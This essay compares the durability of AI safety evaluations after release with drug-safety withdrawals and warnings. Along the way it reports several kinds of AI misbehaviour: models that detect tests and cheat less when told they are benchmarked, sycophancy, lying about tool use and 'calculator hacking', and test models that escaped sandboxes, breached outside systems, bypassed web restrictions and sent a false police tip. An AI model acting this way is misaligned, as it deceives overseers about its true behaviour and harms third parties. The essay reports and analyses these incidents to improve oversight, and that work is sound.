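Replaying real conversations reduces the mismatch, because the test uses queries that people actually sent. It also helps with evaluation awareness, the ability of a language model to recognise tests. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't change its effects in response to being in a trial.

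*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

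Standard tests can be even easier to spot. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations that another copy of the model had taken part in. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of standard tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named like a homework solution. Some of the real users it mistook for testers wanted help with school assignments.

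These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks. A model may not think about the question unprompted, and Li and colleagues note that it could also answer dishonestly. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 27% of one set of tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. Written reasoning can miss some cases, though. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and said that the model did not always put this awareness into words.

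A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a safety finding only if it changes what the model does. Recognition could make a model behave better than it would in real use, but the evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in comparable real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Giving it the wrong purpose shifted its results just as much in the opposite direction.

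A small experiment on a newer model found that it behaved better when told it was being tested, an effect that people worry about. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make cheating look about five times rarer than it is.

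Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and scored whether this awareness had shaped one of its choices. It had done so in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In the post, cheema reasonably complains that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

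Running more of the same tests will not remove the bias that arises when a model recognizes it is being tested. Nobody can yet correct for this bias as they can for the one in early reports on cancer drugs, because its direction seems to depend on the model and on what the model infers the test is for. A finding from tests that closely resemble real use deserves more trust than one from a larger number of obvious tests.

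### A randomised trial of AI help

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities by questioning the model, but the danger from misuse depends on what a person can do with its answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study much like a drug trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who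 judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

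The trial had so little power because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect for people like the participants, but it does not prove that the models gave no help.

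The study also suggests that tests of a model alone can overstate how much it helps a beginner. The models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave wrong genetic sequences, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

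More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The result applies to the models available in mid-2025, and these changed during the trial. Participants in the AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The researchers published the result in February 2026, seven months before Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with a known weapon.

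## How well have AI safety findings held up after release?

The best way to check a test done before release is to compare its results with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done this systematically for one kind of finding, how often a model misbehaves in ordinary conversation. For other kinds, the public evidence is mostly a handful of cases in which something went wrong.

### Forecasts that OpenAI could check

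In OpenAI's replay method, Deployment Simulation, the unreleased model rewrites only the last reply in each of a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. Another model then grades each new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If the grader finds harassment in 40 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts that users will see harassment at that rate. After release, the same grader checks a sample of real replies.

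Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

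The researchers registered only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. They made the other 40 retrospectively, when people were already using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Retrospective forecasts are weaker evidence because researchers can adjust a method, even without meaning to, until it fits results they already know.

Even for GPT-5.4, the published forecasts came after the release. The researchers filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

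The researchers also registered two simpler forecasts for comparison. One used an older OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results from this test in system cards and uses it in launch decisions. The researchers turned its scores into forecasts by fitting a line for each behaviour to the scores and real rates of only three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine behaviours the older test covers. With the forecasts from before the release, the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). It was just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected an error in the comparison figures, but they made the correction after seeing the outcomes and warn against treating the result as confirmation.

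The other comparison is a no-change forecast, which requires no testing and assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for nine, and it was no more accurate overall. The no-change forecast is a base rate from a reference class with one member, the previous model. It did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

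The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, though nobody can tell beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

OpenAI also reports how often each method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 12 times out of 13 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. But nine of the 13 changes come from the retrospective forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, across all nine behaviours that both methods cover, each was right on seven.

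This table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

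The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. That could be luck, since five errors would all fall on the same side by chance about one time in 16. But early reports on cancer drugs erred in the same direction, making the drugs look safer than they later did.

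Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behave. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been perfectly realistic. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better, which anyone with access to the results can check.

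### Can the method find new kinds of misbehaviour?

The forecasts covered only 20 known behaviours, so the researchers also had an automated system search the replies for other problems. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release retrospectively, the search found it. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

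For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The search of real conversations found none. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. The researchers examined about 700,000 replies and assumed that the search would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of samples that size. The conclusion is sound if the search detects everything that appears at least ten times, which is hard to verify for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

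The grader can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome, so a lie it can't detect is missing from both. For some kinds of misbehaviour, it relies on the model's written reasoning for evidence of an intention to deceive, and later models may reason less openly.

The sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and people who have not let OpenAI use their data. Since the method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, its good record applies to fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats. It doesn't show that findings about biological weapons or determined attackers are equally reliable.

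Williams and colleagues have begun to extend the method to models that work as agents, editing files and running commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so they have another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

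Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to catch a large discrepancy in a developer's claims.

### An update that lasted three days

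On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By Sunday, April 27, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, the fastest drug withdrawal in the Canadian data came 231 days after approval.

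Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

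Adding more users to the trial would probably not have helped. People often like being flattered, so a trial that measures whether users like a model can score sycophancy as an improvement. OpenAI thinks something similar went wrong in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

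OpenAI's overall judgement that the update was fit to release proved wrong, but no specific safety finding turned out to be false. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it had not found the update to be free of it. A researcher who counts reversals by checking only whether published findings were true would miss one of the clearest rollbacks on record.

### Problems that took months to find

The GPT-4o problem was easy to notice because it showed up in ordinary conversations with many people. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a less visible problem, in which its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three in which its model Claude had reached the open internet.

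Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates a fourth case to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it only in August, while assembling material for METR, because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. In all four cases, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

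Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

These incidents happened in testing, so they were not failures of a released product, but they show that a developer can hold relevant evidence without knowing it. The January incident was already in Anthropic's records when the company issued the February 11 risk report on Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) reviewed, but nobody noticed the incident for another six months.

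In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

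In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already publicly available, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use, went unnoticed for even longer. It lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's latest risk assessment. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This resembles adding a new warning to a drug, because in both cases new information changes an official judgement about a product already in use.

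The delays range from three days to eleven months. They can't be averaged into a typical detection time because they come only from problems that somebody eventually found. The median time to a drug's first warning is misleading for the same reason.

### How a finding can expire without having been wrong

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers its models as of July 15 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as low. METR's staff reviewed that rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to the models' training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's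 methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The review is therefore useful as a second opinion, but it isn't an independent test of the models.

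The reason for the agreement affects how long the finding will be useful. Suppose a parent leaves cleaning products in an unlocked cupboard because the baby can't crawl yet. The parent is right that the baby is safe, but only until the baby learns to crawl a few months later. If the parent had relied on a lock, that judgement would have stayed correct for longer.

Similarly, a finding that risk is low because a model is not very capable can remain true of the July models without applying to their successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem by listing among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. By the time METR's review appeared on October 20, the finding was 14 weeks old and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. The next pair of models followed less than three weeks later.

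One solution is to say in advance which later models a finding covers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would hold for future models within a specified scope. If a developer states such limits clearly, readers can tell whether a new model falls outside them without waiting for something to go wrong.

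Anthropic later moved from very low to low, partly because it was assessing different models and partly because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The difference in models means the move does not show that the 2025 finding was wrong, but a researcher counting reversals would have to decide how to classify a change with both causes.

The August report also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, a finding that they were below it was wrong when it was made, regardless of what later models can do.

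Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A further increase of 1.5% would bring it to 2. Anthropic was also more hesitant in the private version, where it said that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. Readers of the public version could not see how close the finding was to its limit, and so how soon it might stop being true.

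Even a finding about a single model can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came between releases. Some of the variation within a release may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions or making other adjustments while the model is in use. A rate that OpenAI measures in the first week may therefore be wrong by the tenth, even though the model's name is the same.

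### What would count as a reversal?

To compare AI findings with the drug record, researchers would need events that resemble the ones they count for drugs. These are reasonable counterparts.

| Drug event | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | Developer rolls back or withdraws a released model or update because of harm | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| New boxed warning | Developer restricts a released model because of a new risk, or raises its published risk level | Anthropic's revised rating for known chemical and biological weapons, August 2026 |
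| Safety communication | Developer publishes a correction or a notice of a new problem with a released model | Anthropic's report of the false police tip, October 2026 |

The boxed warning has the least exact AI equivalent. The FDA reserves it for risks of death or serious injury, whereas an AI developer may raise a risk level from very low to low, or restrict a model to prevent a minor nuisance. A count of AI events should therefore record how serious each one was. It should also leave out restrictions that affect only the developer's own work, such as Anthropic's decision to cut web access for its internal evaluations.

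Decisions not to release a model don't belong in the count either. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for an October release, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This resembles the FDA refusing to approve a drug. OpenAI had not cleared the model for release, so there was no clearance to reverse, and counting it as a reversal would penalise the company for acting on its tests. A later version that reaches users would enter the count as a new release.

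To calculate a defensible rate, researchers would first need a list of all releases, including those that caused no trouble. Such a list is hard to compile. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a list based on launch announcements could easily have missed it. Laws that require developers to report incidents may help researchers identify problems, but they don't provide a record of the releases that had none.

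Researchers would also have to follow each release for the same length of time, such as 90 days, or use survival analysis to account for releases with shorter records. Before looking at the outcomes, they would need to write down whether one case is a model, an update or a single finding, how serious an event must be to count, and how to distinguish a finding that was wrong from one that was right at first but no longer applies. They would also have to exclude models retired for ordinary commercial reasons, as a count of drug withdrawals does.

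The incidents described above can't provide a rate, since they are known only because something went wrong. For example, according to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback, the company had by then released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If the April update was one of the five, the rollback rate was 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. GPT-4o is also in this example only because it had a rollback, so the true rate across all models could easily be far lower.

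The forecasts for GPT-5.4 come closer to meeting these requirements. The list of 20 is complete, and the researchers fixed the follow-up period in advance. We can treat each forecast as a finding that a misbehaviour will be no more common than predicted, and count it as reversed if the real rate exceeds the forecast by a chosen factor. We can apply the same rule to the assumption that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

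| Real rate is above the forecast by more than | Simulation forecasts reversed | No-change forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 3 times | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 10 times | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |

As with drugs, the rate depends heavily on the definition. The 25% matches the share of drugs with a serious safety event only because of where the cutoff happens to be set. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all 20 forecasts concern the same model. The follow-up covered only days 7 to 21 after release, so it would have missed a problem that emerged in the second month or one as brief as the GPT-4o update, which was withdrawn within a week.

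## How much do the counts depend on who is looking?

A drug or an AI model enters these counts only after someone notices a harm and connects it to the product, and a regulator or company then decides to act. A low count can therefore mean either that the products are safe or that the monitoring is poor.

The table below follows two invented groups of products, one closely monitored and one badly monitored.

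| | Closely monitored | Badly monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a serious hazard | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that someone notices the harm | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that investigators then connect it to the product | 70% | 50% |
| Chance that the regulator then acts | 90% | 60% |
| Products with a recorded event | 20% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the first four. The badly monitored products are dangerous twice as often, but comparing only the recorded events would make them look safer.

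### From a harmed patient to a new warning

The first sign of a problem is often a voluntary report from a doctor or patient. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions are reported to MedWatch, the FDA's system for collecting these reports. At that rate, a drug that harmed 100 of its million users might produce fewer than ten reports, and the 341 reports of heart rhythm problems with cisapride would represent more than 3,400 cases. The real number may be lower, since doctors are probably more likely to report a dangerous heart rhythm than a rash, and some of the patients would have had the problem without the drug.

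The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so analysts can't calculate a rate from them. Instead, they can compare one drug's reports with those for other drugs. If 10 of the 500 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (2%), compared with 5,000 of a million reports about all other drugs (0.5%), liver failure is four times as common among the new drug's reports. Analysts call this a signal, and it is a reason to investigate. Under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio if doctors leave the same share of cases unreported for every drug and side effect. But if a news story about the new drug and liver failure prompts doctors to send in ten more cases, the ratio nearly doubles even though the drug is no more dangerous.

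The blood thinner dabigatran shows how report counts can mislead. After the FDA approved it in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, a much older drug, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it checked insurance and hospital records and found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and probably saw little reason to report it. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

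The 2012 check used a pilot version of Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run programs the FDA sends them, and send back the totals. Analysts can then see what share of people who filled a prescription later had a heart attack, for example, and compare it with the share among similar patients on another drug. But insurance claims are written for billing and often leave out relevant facts, such as whether a patient smokes. Americans also change insurers, so a cancer that develops ten years after treatment may appear in another company's files.

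If reports and records don't settle whether a drug causes a harm, the FDA can require the company to run a new study. A randomised trial is the best way to find out, and a placebo-controlled trial settled the matter for rofecoxib. Lasser and colleagues noted in 2002 that companies had apparently failed to carry out many of the follow-up studies required of them. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to demand such studies in 2007. Cancer drugs had more safety actions when the FDA had required follow-up studies to examine safety, which may be partly because those studies led to warnings.

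In the last step, the company and the FDA discuss whether the evidence justifies a label change, how strong the wording should be and whether it belongs in a box. There is no formula for these decisions, and they can differ even for the same hazard. The beta-blockers received the same boxed warning in three different years. Lasser and colleagues also found a combination pill that gained a warning about high potassium levels in 1989, while triamterene, one of its two ingredients, didn't get that warning until 1991.

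They also found that in the 1993 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the entry for the antifungal drug ketoconazole had a boxed warning about a life-threatening interaction with the allergy drug terfenadine. The entry for terfenadine had no comparable warning until 1994, so a doctor who looked up only terfenadine in 1993 would not have seen one.

### Four regulators, one set of medicines

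The same medicines can have very different safety records in neighbouring countries. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) covers 185 new medicines that the EU approved from 2001 to 2010. The researchers searched four national regulators' websites for withdrawals and safety letters to doctors, up to April 2013. They found at least one for 53 of the medicines, but all four regulators had issued one for only 17.

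| Regulator | Medicines with a safety letter or withdrawal | Share of the 185 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 50 | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 24% |
| Netherlands | 44 | 24% |
| Spain | 21 | 11% |
| At least one of the four | 53 | 29% |

A base rate calculated from the Spanish website would be less than half of one calculated from the French website. Some medicines were not on sale in every country, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Even when the researchers counted a regulator as agreeing with the others if the medicine was not sold in its country, France and Spain agreed on only a third of the 95 individual letters and withdrawals.

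The comparison covers only what the regulators posted online. Spanish doctors may have received letters that never appeared on the agency's website. Whether they did matters a great deal to patients, but a base rate calculated from the website will be the same low number either way. Italy, Poland and Greece did not post their letters, so the same search in those countries would have found none.

Regulators differed much more over whether to publish a warning than over its timing. When at least two published the same warning, the first and last typically did so only 13 days apart.

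The countries reported withdrawals more consistently, although there were only five. All four countries reported three of them, and all three countries where the fourth medicine was on sale reported its withdrawal. The researchers found the fifth withdrawal, of the sepsis drug Xigris, on only two of the four websites. Withdrawals are therefore probably better than safety letters for comparing places with different monitoring, though they are much rarer.

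### Warnings about risks that were already known

A drug can be withdrawn or given a new warning because of a risk that testing had already found. Before the FDA approved alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, in February 2000, trials had linked it to ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel. The drug left the market that November because of the same condition. In 2002 the FDA accepted the risk again and allowed the drug back under restrictions, but only for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved, who had more to gain from it.

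Lasser and colleagues give a second example, the antibiotic grepafloxacin. The FDA approved it despite reports that it disturbed the heart's electrical rhythm and two deaths that might have been related. It later left the market because of its effects on the heart. In both cases, the trials had found the kind of harm that led to the withdrawal. Reviewers may have underestimated how common or severe the harm would be, or they may have been too willing to accept it. Larger trials designed only to find unknown side effects would not have addressed the second problem.

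Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A statement published alongside the study by Lasser and colleagues listed three drugs still on sale in the United States that other countries had withdrawn for safety reasons. One was the antibiotic trovafloxacin, with nine reported deaths or liver transplants. A count of withdrawals would include these drugs in the countries that withdrew them but not in the United States.

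*A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) examined the evidence behind boxed warnings, using 225 entries in the FDA's list of label changes from January 2015 to January 2024. These comprised 65 new warnings, 151 revisions and nine removals. Evidence from after approval supported 78% of the new and revised warnings. Another 19% rested on studies done before approval and 2% on animal studies. The paper doesn't report these shares separately for new warnings, but the figures suggest that a fair number of warnings came from re-examining older evidence.

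The entries are also spread unevenly over time, with 40% in 2023 alone. Rajendran and colleagues could not establish why. A likely reason is that the FDA updated the warnings for whole classes of drugs that year, including opioid painkillers and the stimulants used for attention disorders. Addiction was the most common subject in the list, at 31%. If so, the peak reflects the timing of the FDA's reviews rather than an increase in the drugs' danger.

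### Warnings that regulators later remove

The nine removals show that the FDA sometimes changes its mind about whether a risk needs a boxed warning. Besides the amputation warning on canagliflozin, it removed one about bone cancer, based on studies in rats, from the osteoporosis drug teriparatide in 2020. In 2021 it moved the boxed warning about suddenly stopping propranolol, a beta-blocker, to the ordinary warnings section of the label. Other beta-blockers got boxed warnings for much the same hazard in the 1980s. The FDA still considered the hazard real but no longer thought it needed the most prominent warning on the label.

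The best-known recent removal of boxed warnings involved hormone treatments for menopause. These products had carried the warnings since 2003, after a large trial called the Women's Health Initiative linked them to several serious conditions. In November 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, but kept the one about cancer of the womb lining for oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. The agency did not dispute the trial's measurements, but argued that they did not apply to the younger women who now use most of these products. It said the women in the trial were 63 on average, more than ten years past the usual start of menopause, and took a formulation that is no longer common.

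Some doctors had wanted this change for years. Others objected that the FDA had relied on a panel of invited experts, many of whom already favoured the treatments, instead of one of its formal advisory committees. The studies of new drugs described earlier count every new warning, even if the FDA later removes it. From 2015 to early 2024, the FDA removed about one warning for every seven it added, so a researcher who wants to know how many warnings survive further evidence would have to track removals too.

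### What AI developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models report some incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU has its own rules.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
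|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | Serious incidents, including a single death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
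| If someone is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2028 |

The California column follows the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website, and the New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

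The two states set a high threshold. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

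Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. They conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires showing both that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the incident pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. A California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

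A drug manufacturer has to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction in a single patient, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible, and the agency looks for patterns later. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, the developer often has to work out what an incident means before it knows whether it must report it. Arnold and Llerena argue convincingly that this defeats the purpose of reporting, since authorities need the reports to judge the risk.

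A developer's report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It doesn't have to explain how the developer found the problem or how long that took. The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery can take. Anthropic found its January incident in August. If the incident had qualified, the company would have had until late August or early September to report it to California.

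Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, but the FDA publishes the individual reports it receives about drugs, with patients' names removed, and regularly lists the possible new risks it finds in them. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027. If it shows no incidents, that could mean there were none, none met the threshold, or developers did not report them. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

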